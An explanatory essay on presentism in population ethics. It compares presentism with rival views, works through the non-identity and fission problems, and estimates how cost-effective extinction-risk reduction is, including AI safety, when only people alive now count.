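# Presentism in population ethics: what follows if only people alive now count

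## What does presentism say, and how does it differ from its rivals?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people ever live, who they are and how well their lives go. Presentism is the view within it that, in judging whether one outcome is better than another, only the welfare of people who exist at the time of the decision counts. In a decision made today, a two-year-old girl's welfare counts in full, including her welfare at eighty, but a brother whom her parents will conceive next year doesn't count until he exists.

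Presentism is of practical interest in large part because it conflicts with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists want to prevent human extinction largely for the sake of people not yet born, who could vastly outnumber everyone now alive, whereas presentists don't count those future people at all.

### Making people happy and making happy people

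Discussions of the subject tend to start from a line the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Hilary Greaves's survey *Population axiology* (2017) turns this slogan into a principle of neutrality, on which adding a person to the world, while leaving everyone else's welfare unchanged, makes the world neither better nor worse. A person-affecting view is one on which adding a happy person does not in itself make the world better. The words "in itself" matter because a new child may delight its grandparents and later pay for their pensions, and someone with a person-affecting view can count those benefits.

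The slogan rests on an argument as well as an intuition. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, traces many person-affecting views to two claims. The first is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. The philosopher John Broome defended the second claim by arguing that if existing were better for a person, never existing would have been worse for her, but if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Together, the two claims imply that a happy child whose birth affects nobody else does not improve the world.

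But the argument works equally well for misery. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, swaps "better" and "worse" in Broome's reasoning and gets the result that creating a child who will know only pain does not make the world worse. Hardly anyone accepts that, so many philosophers prefer asymmetric versions, on which people whose lives would not be worth living always count, while possible happy people do not. Beckstead also distinguishes strict versions, which ignore the excluded people's interests, from moderate ones, which give those interests less weight. Plain presentism is strict and symmetric, so future people count for nothing, whether their lives are good or bad.

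Turning neutrality into a ranking of outcomes is difficult. Suppose "neutral" means "equally good", and compare a world without Dora, the same world with Dora at a welfare level of 5, and the same world with Dora at 100. If adding Dora is neutral, both worlds that contain her are exactly as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other. But Dora at 100 is surely better than Dora at 5. Greaves, who takes this argument from Broome, concludes that the equal-goodness reading cannot be right. A presentist can consistently keep that reading, but must then accept the counterintuitive claim that, as long as Dora does not yet exist, the difference between 5 and 100 has no bearing on which world is better.

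### Four answers to the question of who counts

Presentism belongs to a group of theories that Greaves calls non-impartial, because each of them picks out some people whose welfare matters and sets the rest aside. She contrasts them with totalism, which has no such restriction. The people who count are:

- for a presentist, those who exist now;
- for a necessitarian, those who will exist whichever of the available options we choose;
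- for an actualist, those who actually exist at some time, past, present or future, including anyone who comes to exist because of what we choose;
- for a totalist, everyone who exists in the outcome under judgment, so that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare.

The views also have different motivations. Greaves's 2015 seminar notes, *Week 3*, describe presentism as an openly partial morality, in which a person's "moral club" consists of her contemporaries. Actualists start from the thought that merely possible people have no interests to protect, because no such people exist. Necessitarians start from another of Narveson's remarks, that morality concerns how we treat whatever people there are.

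Necessitarians count everyone presentists count, because anyone alive now will have existed whatever we do. Actualists count everyone necessitarians count, because anyone who exists on every option exists on the option we actually take.

Suppose Ann is alive, Ben will be born whatever we do, and Cal will be born only if we take option 3. All four theorists add up the welfare of the people they count, and disagree only about whom to count.

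| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's welfare | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Ben's welfare | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Cal's welfare | never exists | never exists | 8 |
| Presentist total (Ann) | **10** | 9 | 8 |
| Necessitarian total (Ann and Ben) | 12 | **17** | 16 |
| Actualist total if we choose 1 or 2 (Ann and Ben) | 12 | **17** | 16 |
| Actualist total if we choose 3 (all three) | 12 | 17 | **24** |
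| Totalist total (all three) | 12 | 17 | **24** |

The presentist picks option 1. Under option 2, Ann would lose one unit and Ben would gain six, but Ben doesn't exist yet, so the presentist doesn't count his gain. The necessitarian does count it and picks option 2, but rejects option 3, where Ann would lose another unit for the sake of Cal, who need never exist. The totalist picks option 3 because they think Cal's eight units easily outweigh Ann's loss of one.

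The actualist's answer depends on what we do. If we choose option 2, Cal never exists, so only Ann and Ben count, and option 2 comes out best. If we choose option 3, Cal is an actual person whose welfare counts, and option 3 comes out best. Option 1 does not come out best even if we choose it, because option 2 would then be better.

In other cases, whichever option we choose turns out to be wrong. The seminar notes describe a choice between creating one person with welfare 10 and creating her with welfare 11 alongside a second person with welfare −100. If we leave out the second person, only the first counts, so we should have chosen the option that gives her 11. If we create the second person, that person's misery counts, so we should have chosen the other option. Greaves lists two replies an actualist could give. One is that the theory is an account of which acts are right, not a method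 for deciding. The other is to add a rule that we should choose only acts that would still be right under the theory once we had chosen them. That rule would permit both option 2 and option 3 in Ann's case, but it doesn't help when no act meets this condition.

Necessitarianism has a different weakness: its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. Suppose there is also an option 4, in which Ben is never born and Ann lives alone at a welfare level of 5. Nobody wants option 4, but once it is available, Ben's existence depends on which option is chosen, so necessitarians leave him out of the sum. The totals become 10, 9, 8 and 5, so option 1 is now the best and the ranking matches the presentist's.

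Presentism is simpler in both respects, because who is alive at the moment of decision doesn't depend on what we choose or could have chosen. Its difficulties arise because it excludes so many people. If everyone in two possible futures has yet to be born, a presentist must rank those futures as equally good, even if one is blissful and the other hellish.

### Two other ideas that presentism resembles

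In metaphysics, "presentism" is the name of a different thesis, that only present things exist, so that neither Socrates nor the first person on Mars is part of reality. Neither thesis implies the other. Someone who thinks that the future is as real as the present can still hold that future people's welfare doesn't count, and someone who thinks that the future does not exist can still want it to go well for whoever turns up. ("Necessitarianism" has an unrelated metaphysical sense as well.)

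Presentism is easier to confuse with discounting, and that confusion has more practical consequences. Discounting by date gives welfare less weight the later it occurs, whoever enjoys it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the two-year-old girl's welfare at eighty gets about a tenth of its full weight, while her brother's first months, a year or so from now, get nearly all of theirs. A presentist gives full weight to the girl's welfare at eighty and none to her brother's. The two ideas can also be combined. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist, first without discounting and then with a 3% annual rate applied to those people's future years.

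Longtermists reject both presentism and the discounting of future welfare. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, writes that whether someone is born in 1960 or 2960 makes no difference to the moral value of their welfare. But arguments against discounting don't automatically count against presentism, since a presentist need not prefer earlier welfare to later welfare.

### The non-identity problem

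In the table, Ben's birth was guaranteed. Few real future people are certain to be born, because our choices affect who comes to exist. This gives rise to the non-identity problem, one of the best-known puzzles in the field.

Who you are plausibly depends on which egg and which sperm you came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that if your parents had waited a few months, they would almost certainly have had a different child, and that even with a split-second delay, a different sperm would probably have fertilized the egg. The same is true of every earlier generation. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

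The non-identity problem arises when a choice both changes who is born and leaves later people badly off. In Parfit's main example, a community can conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that. But the two policies lead to different jobs, journeys and marriages, and so to different children being conceived. The people who later live in the depleted world would never have existed under conservation, so if their lives are still worth living, depletion has not made any of them worse off. Most people are confident that depletion is wrong, but nothing seems to be wrong with it if an outcome can be bad only by being bad for someone.

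A totalist can object to depletion because it leaves the world with less welfare than it might have had. (Totalism's indifference to who has the welfare causes other problems, such as having to prefer an enormous population of people with lives barely worth living to a smaller, flourishing one.) A necessitarian can't object, because no one living three centuries from now exists under both policies. None of those people is necessary, so only the slight gain to people living sooner counts, and it favors depletion. A presentist reaches the same verdict without comparing who exists under each policy, because the people of three centuries from now aren't alive yet.

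### How necessitarianism comes close to presentism

The example generalises to any action with widespread, long-lasting effects. Wilkinson takes it as obvious that such actions change the circumstances in which people conceive, and that after several centuries the population is almost entirely different from what it would otherwise have been. For a necessitarian, the people who count are those already alive and the future people who will exist whatever we do. With any large policy, the second group shrinks every decade until almost nobody is left in it.

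The point holds without the biology for choices about extinction. If humanity dies out under one of the available options, nobody born after that date exists under every option, so none of those people are necessary.

Over shorter periods, the two views do have different implications. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that governments routinely plan for people such as the residents of flood plains in 2042, and that a presentist would have to ignore those who don't yet exist. The objection is fair but limited, since most of the adults of 2042 are already alive and presentism would mainly leave out the children. A necessitarian can count some of those children too, when the project is local enough not to affect most conceptions.

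A necessitarian could also resist the convergence by loosening the criteria for being the same person across outcomes. Thornley describes a choice between creating Healthy, with a welfare level of 100, and Unhealthy, a different person with a level of 1. On what he calls narrow views, both are extra people, and we may create either. On wide views, we treat the two as counterparts, as if one person could have had either life, and we must create Healthy. A wide necessitarian can therefore condemn depletion, but she can't condemn extinction in the same way, because an outcome in which nobody is born contains no counterparts for the people who would otherwise have lived.

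Shulman (2019), in *Person-affecting views may be dominated*, raises the possibility that technology will one day let a mind divide in two. If both resulting minds count as continuing the original person, people alive today could grow into a vast population, all of them necessary. The usual longtermist arguments would then hold on a person-affecting view, and a presentist who accepted that account of survival would have to accept them too. This scenario depends on a contested view of personal identity and a speculative technology, so the convergence still holds for ordinary purposes.

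### Who holds these views

Greaves reports that presentism has few, if any, serious defenders, although people writing carelessly sometimes make presentist remarks. She names David Heyd, in a 1992 book, as an explicit advocate of necessitarianism, and describes Peter Singer, who calls it the "prior existence" view, as sympathetic without strongly advocating it. She considers actualism perhaps the most popular of the three. On the totalist side, Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) say in *Population Ethics* that utilitarians largely agree in rejecting person-affecting views but still disagree about what should replace them.

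In a more recent survey, Thornley reads Frances Kamm's view as largely presentist, which would give the position at least one serious sympathiser. He finds Heyd's 1992 view necessitarian in some places and actualist in others, and says that Singer discusses necessitarianism but does not endorse it. The categories seem much clearer than the philosophers' own statements, and an author's name seems a poor guide to which view is being discussed.

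Writers on AI often say "person-affecting" when they mean a focus on people who already exist. Bostrom contrasts a "person-affecting perspective", concerned with the interests of existing people, with an "impersonal" one that includes all possible future generations. In Greaves's vocabulary, the first is presentism. When the decision is when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), substituting presentism for necessitarianism probably changes little, because the launch would alter nearly every later conception. Substituting presentism for an asymmetric view matters more. Someone with an asymmetric view may be untroubled by a future without people but still care a great deal about preventing a future full of miserable people, which a presentist could not count as bad at all.

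## Can presentism be defended?

Presentists can start from the widely shared thought that not creating someone wrongs nobody. A couple who neglect their two children wrong them, but the same couple would wrong nobody by deciding against a third. In a case Beckstead describes, a philanthropist can either pay for operations that restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they wouldn't otherwise have had. The children would have sight and everything else in a good life, so a totalist has reason to pay the couples. Most of us would pay for the operations. Beckstead rejects person-affecting views, but he counts this as the case that most favours them.

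Presentists also never have to sacrifice the living for people who may never exist. Thornley imagines that everyone alive could accept a life barely worth living in exchange for a slightly better chance of a billion-year future containing a hundred quadrillion wonderful lives. A totalist who weights outcomes by their probability must accept if the sacrifice raises that chance by at least about 8 in 100 million, because eight billion lives are about that share of a hundred quadrillion. (Thornley's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A presentist would refuse even if the sacrifice made that future certain.

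Both attractions belong to person-affecting views in general. The "moral club" idea in Greaves's seminar notes, *Week 3*, favours presentism in particular. Some moral reasons are agent-relative, meaning they depend on who is acting. For example, a father has a reason to feed his daughter that strangers don't share. A presentist extends this to all of morality, with contemporaries in the place of family. On this view, our great-grandchildren will matter to the people of their own time, much as other people's children matter to their own parents. A defender could add that contemporaries can cooperate with us and hold us to account, which people not yet born can't do.

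Physics may make it hard to say exactly who is alive now. On the "block universe" picture, past, present and future are equally real and no moment is objectively the present. Asked about this in the interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser), Beckstead answered that it defeats a very precise presentism but not a rough version. We all understand a statement about how many people are alive now, and our choices don't yet affect anyone far enough away for the imprecision to matter. That seems right, so the serious objections to presentism are moral ones.

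The thought about victims supports presentism less than it first appears to. A child who lives only in pain is a victim as soon as he exists, so people who reason from victims' complaints tend to end up with an asymmetric view instead. Beckstead doubts that their reasoning justifies even that view. He sees no theoretical reason to consider victims but ignore beneficiaries, and a happy child we create is a beneficiary in the same way that a miserable one is a victim.

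### People who don't exist yet

A presentist must rank a blissful future and a hellish one as equally good if everyone in them has yet to be born. Greaves calls this case "future bliss or hell", with populations of the same size, and finds the ranking "obviously absurd". It is hard to disagree. If the hellish future made one living person even slightly better off, the presentist would have to prefer it. The moral club doesn't help much, since a man who cares most about his own family still thinks it matters whether strangers live in torment.

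A presentist might reply that the view was never meant to rank such futures. Lukas Gloor defends person-affecting views along these lines in a comment on *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*. He uses them to decide whom an altruist should set out to help, namely people who exist or surely will, but not to decide what is best for people who may never exist. Towards those people he would follow only a minimal rule, "don't be a jerk". That rule would presumably forbid choosing hell, but only because future people's misery counts, so anyone who adopts it has given up strict presentism.

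The post gives more ordinary examples. An official spends a year on a kindergarten curriculum that reaches classrooms six years later, when most of the pupils are five. None of those five-year-olds existed when she did the work, so a presentist would have given their education no weight, but would have thought a second-grade curriculum worth writing because its pupils were already alive. A hiker leaves broken glass on a path, returns ten years later and sees a child cut herself on it. A presentist must say that her injury had a bearing on whether to clean up the glass if she is eleven, but not if she is eight.

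Beckstead makes a similar point about HIV. Presentists who think that a fetus is not yet a person must prefer a programme that stops mothers infecting children already born to one that protects unborn children, even if the second would prevent many more infections.

### Now or in 2031

A presentist's priorities also change in ways she can foresee. Suppose a town can remove lead from the site of a future school in 2026, at a cost of 1 to its residents. If it waits until 2031, removal will cost the same residents 20. If it never removes the lead, children born in 2030 will suffer a harm of 100.

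| What the town does | Cost to residents alive in 2026 | Harm to children born in 2030 | Presentist's total in 2026 | Presentist's total in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans up in 2026 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no longer available |
| Cleans up in 2031 | 20 | 0 | −20 | **−20** |
| Never cleans up | 0 | 100 | **0** | −100 |

In 2026 the presentist prefers to do nothing. By 2031 the children exist, so harm to them counts in full, and she gives up 20. She ends up with the plan she ranked last in 2026.

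A presentist who foresees that she will pay 20 in 2031 has a reason to pay 1 today, for the residents' sake. But suppose that for 0.5 she could seal the site so that nobody could ever clean it. Sealing costs present people less than either clean-up, so she should prefer it in 2026, though she will regret it in 2031.

Economists who give later welfare less weight face a related charge. The philosopher John Broome argues that policymaking with predictable reversals of this kind "is not consistent with rational agency". Mogensen defends the economists in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (𝛿 is their symbol for the rate at which welfare loses weight over time). Two people are not irrational just because one believes a claim that the other denies. Likewise, successive generations are different people with different loyalties, so their preferences need not agree.

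This reply is fairly convincing over two centuries but much less so over five years, when most of the town's people are still the same. A presentist could say that her loyalties will have changed by 2031, as they would if she adopted a child. But someone who knows that she will adopt, and can make her house safe at a cost of 1 now or 20 later, would do it now.

The more common defence is that living people care about their descendants. If seeing the children poisoned would cause the town's residents distress of 30, never cleaning up scores −30 in 2026, so the presentist accepts the loss of 1 and cleans up straight away. This probably covers many everyday cases, but the sum still leaves out the children's own loss of 100. If the children will be born to newcomers whom the residents barely think about, the distress might be only 0.5, which is less than 1, so the presentist leaves the lead in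 the ground. Harm that occurs after everyone now alive has died is even harder to include. A presentist could count it as frustrating the wishes of the dead, but not if welfare consists only of how people feel.

In one of Beckstead's cases, everyone freely decides to have no children, nobody minds, and they are all slightly better off as a result. Beckstead thinks this would be very bad, but no appeal to existing people's interests can explain why. In Thornley's version, humanity will end with the present generation unless he scratches his finger, and a presentist has to say that he should not scratch it. People who are already neutral about creating happy people may accept both verdicts, so these cases seem less damaging to presentism than the future bliss or hell case, in which the presentist ignores people in agony.

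### Repairing the view

An obvious repair is to count future people only when their lives would be bad. That deals with hell, but Beckstead argues that it makes every birth look like a risk not worth taking. A mother might have to choose between two prospects for a child she has yet to conceive. One is a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living. The other is the certainty of a life that is neither good nor bad. On a strict asymmetric view, the possible bad life counts against the first prospect but the likely good life doesn't count in its favor, so she should choose the second. The same reasoning implies that a future in which nearly everybody flourishes and a few people suffer terribly is worse than no future at all.

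The next repair is to give future people some weight, but less than existing people. Beckstead objects that no weight makes these moderate views work in every case. Suppose that restoring someone's sight is worth 20 and a new good life is worth 100. At a weight of 50%, the philanthropist's ten new lives count for 500 and the ten operations for 200, so he should pay for the pregnancies. The view was meant to avoid that verdict. He should prefer the operations only if the weight is below 20%.

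But a low weight has bad consequences for public health. Beckstead imagines a choice between protecting toddlers alive today from a disease and protecting a larger number of toddlers a few years from now. At a weight of 5%, sparing one toddler today justifies letting almost twenty fall ill later.

Combining a low weight with the asymmetry doesn't help much. Suppose a child has a 95% chance of a life at 100 and a 5% chance of a life at −100. If good future lives are weighted at 5% and bad ones in full, the expected value is 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100, or −0.25, so having the child is worse than having one with a neutral life. Without the asymmetry, a life at −100 would count as only −5, so we would have to create someone with such a life to spare a living person a loss of 6.

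Beckstead admits that the philanthropist's case is a problem for views without any such restriction, but he thinks it is the smaller problem. His argument is more persuasive the more one trusts intuitions about invented cases. The toddler case is the strongest part of his argument because governments actually make choices of that kind.

### When one person becomes two

Thornley's argument targets the attractions of person-affecting views. He supposes that surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half in an exact copy of her body, creating two people, Lefty and Righty, each with her memories and character. If she doesn't divide, she lives a life worth 80. If she does, she has 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty each have 100 after it.

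If Lefty and Righty count as new people, only Anna's welfare matters, and presentism forbids the operation because 80 is more than 70. Yet dividing seems better for Anna. If only Lefty had survived, Anna would have gone on to enjoy another 100, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival as well could turn this into a loss. Presentism therefore seems to be wrong about what is good for the only person whose welfare it counts.

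Alternatively, Lefty and Righty might count as continuing Anna's life, so that their welfare gets full weight. Presentism then faces new versions of totalism's problems. If everyone could divide enough times, we would have to replace a world of wonderful lives with a vast crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living. We could also have to make enormous sacrifices today for a tiny chance of a long future populated by people who divide.

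Counting each of them at half weight doesn't work either. Compare three outcomes:

| | No division | Division B | Division C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, before any division | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Lefty | never exists | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | never exists | 10 | 60 |

Division B seems better for Anna than not dividing, since 10 followed by 90 as Lefty is already more than 80, and Righty's life is also good. Division C seems better than B because it is more equal and has a higher total. So C should be better for Anna than not dividing. But with Lefty and Righty each given half weight, C comes to 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than 80, so the theory implies that she should not divide.

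A presentist can object that nobody divides, so the cases have no bearing on what to do now. That is true, but Thornley argues that avoiding totalism's unpleasant implications was a large part of the reason to accept a person-affecting view. If the same implications return as soon as people can divide, avoiding them in ordinary cases looks like weaker evidence that the view is correct. His argument assumes that what matters in survival is the sort of continuity Anna has with both successors, which some philosophers would deny.

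### What necessitarianism gains and what it costs

Necessitarians avoid much of the trouble with everyday cases. The kindergarten pupils will presumably be born whichever curriculum the official writes, so their education counts. If the clean-up doesn't affect who has children, the town's children will exist in 2030 whatever the town decides, so a necessitarian pays 1 in 2026. Necessitarianism solves only half of the problem of future bliss or hell. If the same people would live in either future, a necessitarian ranks bliss higher. If different people would live in each, none of them is necessary and the two futures tie.

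A necessitarian's ranking of two options can change when another becomes available, as it did once Ben's birth was no longer guaranteed. If the town could also prevent all births until 2032, a necessitarian would stop counting the children of 2030 and leave the lead in the soil, even if nobody proposed preventing births. Necessitarianism therefore makes a child's claim to clean soil depend on whether the council has the power to ban births, so it is not obviously an improvement on presentism.

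*Week 3* has a more abstract example, with three groups of people and three outcomes:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10 | never exists | 5 |
| Second group | 5 | 10 | never exists |
| Third group | never exists | 5 | 10 |

Between A and B, only the second group exists either way, so B is better. Between B and C, only the third group does, so C is better. Between C and A, only the first group does, so A is better. It seems someone could offer the necessitarian one swap after another, charging a small fee each time, until she is back where she started. Greaves notes the reply that a necessitarian who sees this coming needn't accept the first swap, and that her rankings are not circular within any single set of options. These replies may protect her from exploitation, but they don't make the view's implications in the council example more attractive.

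### Partiality without exclusion

The moral club may be worth keeping in a weaker form. Mogensen points out that he cares most about his wife without thinking other people have a lower moral status. He argues that we may likewise give extra weight to the generations closest to us, because they are our children and grandchildren, and less to each generation after that. But this weight is a "top up" on the concern we owe everybody, so our descendants can never count for less than strangers alive today.

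Mogensen's rule limits how steeply we can discount. Discounting welfare by 1.5% a year for 500 years would mean valuing a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to each of 1,710 distant descendants. Under his rule, we could do that only if we also favoured one relative over 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive. His argument also doesn't support a line between people alive now and people born next year, since next year's babies are among the relatives he would favour.

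In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek also argue that concern for future welfare should decline over time, partly because of special duties. On both proposals, future people count for something, so hell for them is worse than bliss.

Another option is to drop the assumption that we must always do what is best. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses a woman who can conceive now and have a blind child, or wait a year and have a different child who can see. He suggests that waiting would be better but may not be obligatory. She is permitted to have a blind child rather than none, and to have no child rather than a sighted one, so anyone who thinks she is not permitted to have the blind child rather than the sighted one needs to explain why.

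Higher stakes don't necessarily create an obligation either. Many philosophers think we should rescue a man from an hour of painful electric shocks even if this interrupts a World Cup broadcast, however many millions are watching. Someone who reasons this way can refuse to ruin the lives of people alive now for the sake of a vast future, while admitting that the vast future would be better. Thornley himself notes that this avoids extreme sacrifice without a person-affecting view, which removes one of the main reasons for being a presentist.

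The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that we have strong person-directed reasons to care about people who already exist, and weaker impersonal reasons to bring good lives into existence. This explains why deciding to have another child is no substitute for saving one who is drowning, and why a flourishing future is better than an empty planet. Chappell still has to say how much weaker the impersonal reasons are, so something like Beckstead's dilemma about weights may return. But weaker reasons can add up when enough lives are at stake, and Beckstead calculates that shaping the far future remains very important even if extra people get only 1% of the usual weight.

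## How much does preventing extinction matter if only existing people count?

Human extinction would normally kill everyone alive at the time and prevent anyone from living afterwards. Totalists count both losses, while presentists count only the deaths, and only those of people already alive when the decision is made.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) describes a case that isolates the second loss. Suppose we discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of us dies. In Beckstead's similar case, the living gained only slightly from having no children. Here they gain about 900 years each, so a presentist should strongly favour the outcome. Parfit thinks it would probably be very much worse than one in which humanity continues,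 given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. But he grants that the opposing principle, that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one, is "not obviously mistaken".

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, concede that on a person-affecting approach extinction "would not be so bad", and might even be good. This fairly describes how such views treat the loss of future generations, but it is misleading about the deaths of people alive now. To a presentist, a catastrophe that caused extinction tomorrow would mean about eight billion premature deaths, which is worse than anything that has ever happened.

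Presentists deny that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2025) explains that the larger difference is between the first two outcomes if only the present generation counts, and between the last two if all generations do. With eight billion people alive, the second outcome kills 7.92 billion, and the third kills 80 million more. So a presentist has strong reason to prevent mass death, but little reason to build refuges from which a few survivors could restart civilisation.

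### The price of saving an existing life

Longtermists usually defend spending on extinction risk with an expected-value calculation. Greaves and her co-authors suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives an expected future population of 100 trillion. They use Matheny's (2007) estimate, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system would cut this century's risk of an extinction-level impact from one in a million to one in two million. That reduction of one in two million, multiplied by 100 trillion people, is equivalent to saving 50 million lives at $400 each.

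A presentist can use the same estimate but has to replace 100 trillion with eight billion. The system then saves 4,000 lives in expectation, at $5 million each. The cost per life rises by a factor of 12,500, the ratio of the two populations, so this factor is the same for every extinction risk.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give figures for two other risks. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century at 0.1%, which they consider highly conservative, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. For pandemics, they use an extinction risk of about 1 in 22,000 and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would also reduce it by a hundredth.

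| | Cost | Cut in risk | Cost per life, 100 trillion future people | Existing lives saved | Cost per existing life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid deflection | $20 billion | 1 in 2 million | $400 | 4,000 | $5 million |
| Pandemic prevention | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | $5,500 | 3,600 | $69 million |
| AI safety, if the risk is 0.1% | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $1 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
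| AI safety, if the risk is 5% | $1 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 2 cents | 4 million | $250 |

Bednets, which protect people from malarial mosquitoes, are a natural comparison. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that they cost about $4,000 per life saved, and GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives a more recent estimate of $5,500, for grants made in 2022–2024. On these numbers, a presentist should choose bednets over asteroid deflection, because bednets are about a thousand times as cost-effective at saving existing people.

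The comparison is much closer for AI. If the risk is 0.1%, saving an existing life through AI safety costs about three times as much as saving one with bednets at $4,000. If the risk is 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite, it costs a sixteenth as much. The costs are equal at a risk of about 0.3%. People who disagree about whether a presentist should fund AI safety may therefore disagree only about how dangerous AI is.

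They may also disagree about what the money would achieve. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on this. If $1 billion averted only one in 2,000 AI catastrophes, rather than one in 100, the cost per existing life saved would be $5,000 even at a risk of 5%.

Matheny thought the present generation's interests justified a lot of spending on asteroid defense. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that ordinary valuations of life would warrant $16 billion to $32 billion a year, even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. The extinction risk alone can hardly justify that much, because 4,000 lives over a century is only 40 a year. Smaller impacts, which would kill many people without ending humanity, may explain the difference. A presentist has to count those deaths too, and a calculation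 limited to extinction omits them.

### Why these sums are only illustrations

The estimate of $12,500 per death averted assumes that all eight billion of us will still be alive when the catastrophe would have struck. If it comes late in the century, many of us will have died by then. If only one in eight were still alive, the cost would rise to $100,000 per death averted, and the people saved would be old. The AI figures also assume that the catastrophe kills everyone, although Greaves and MacAskill's "catastrophe" includes takeovers that some people might survive.

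The bednet figure needs a smaller correction. Malaria mostly kills children under five, and some of the children who will sleep under a net haven't been born when the donor pays for it. If these children made up a fifth of those saved, a presentist would have to raise GiveWell's cost per life saved from $5,500 to about $6,900.

Counting lives rather than years of life also makes extinction prevention look better than it is. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) starts from a world population of 7.6 billion, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the risk by a hundredth. His model gives an average cost of $9,200 per year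 of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

As Lewis points out, that is good value by the standards of rich countries' health spending, but it is poor value compared with the best global health programmes. Using bed nets to save a small child with 60 years ahead of her costs about $90 per year of life. Lewis's assumptions about risk are fairly cautious, though, and if extinction is ten times as likely as he assumes, his figure should be divided by ten.

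Lewis calculates the value of reducing the risk in a single year because the answer depends on when the money is spent. Judged from today, the same project ten years from now is worth less to a presentist, since some of the people who count will have died and people born after today don't count. Presentism therefore favours work on near-term dangers. A necessitarian, by contrast, can count everyone who would be killed by an extinction a century away, provided that the effort to prevent it doesn't change who is born in the meantime.

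### What a government should pay

Governments usually judge a measure by whether it protects their citizens at a price those citizens would be willing to pay, not by whether the money could save more lives abroad. Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that by this standard the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter at all.

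They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, combining a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war into a total of about 17% over the next hundred years. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

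Their package of precautions includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The calculation has four steps:

- The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the cut saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
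- At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The $7 million comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

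Presentists would count only the part of the $646 billion that goes to people who already exist. Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans alive today would get about 80% of the years of life saved. That share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. They consider their inputs conservative. With a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, which they think is more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the cost. If the government also uses the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

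The weakest input is the estimated cut in risk. If the package reduced risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points, its benefits would no longer cover its cost on the conservative assumptions, counting only living Americans. Shulman and Thornley don't fully defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points. They ask us to imagine a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Their argument about pandemics is firmer. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost.

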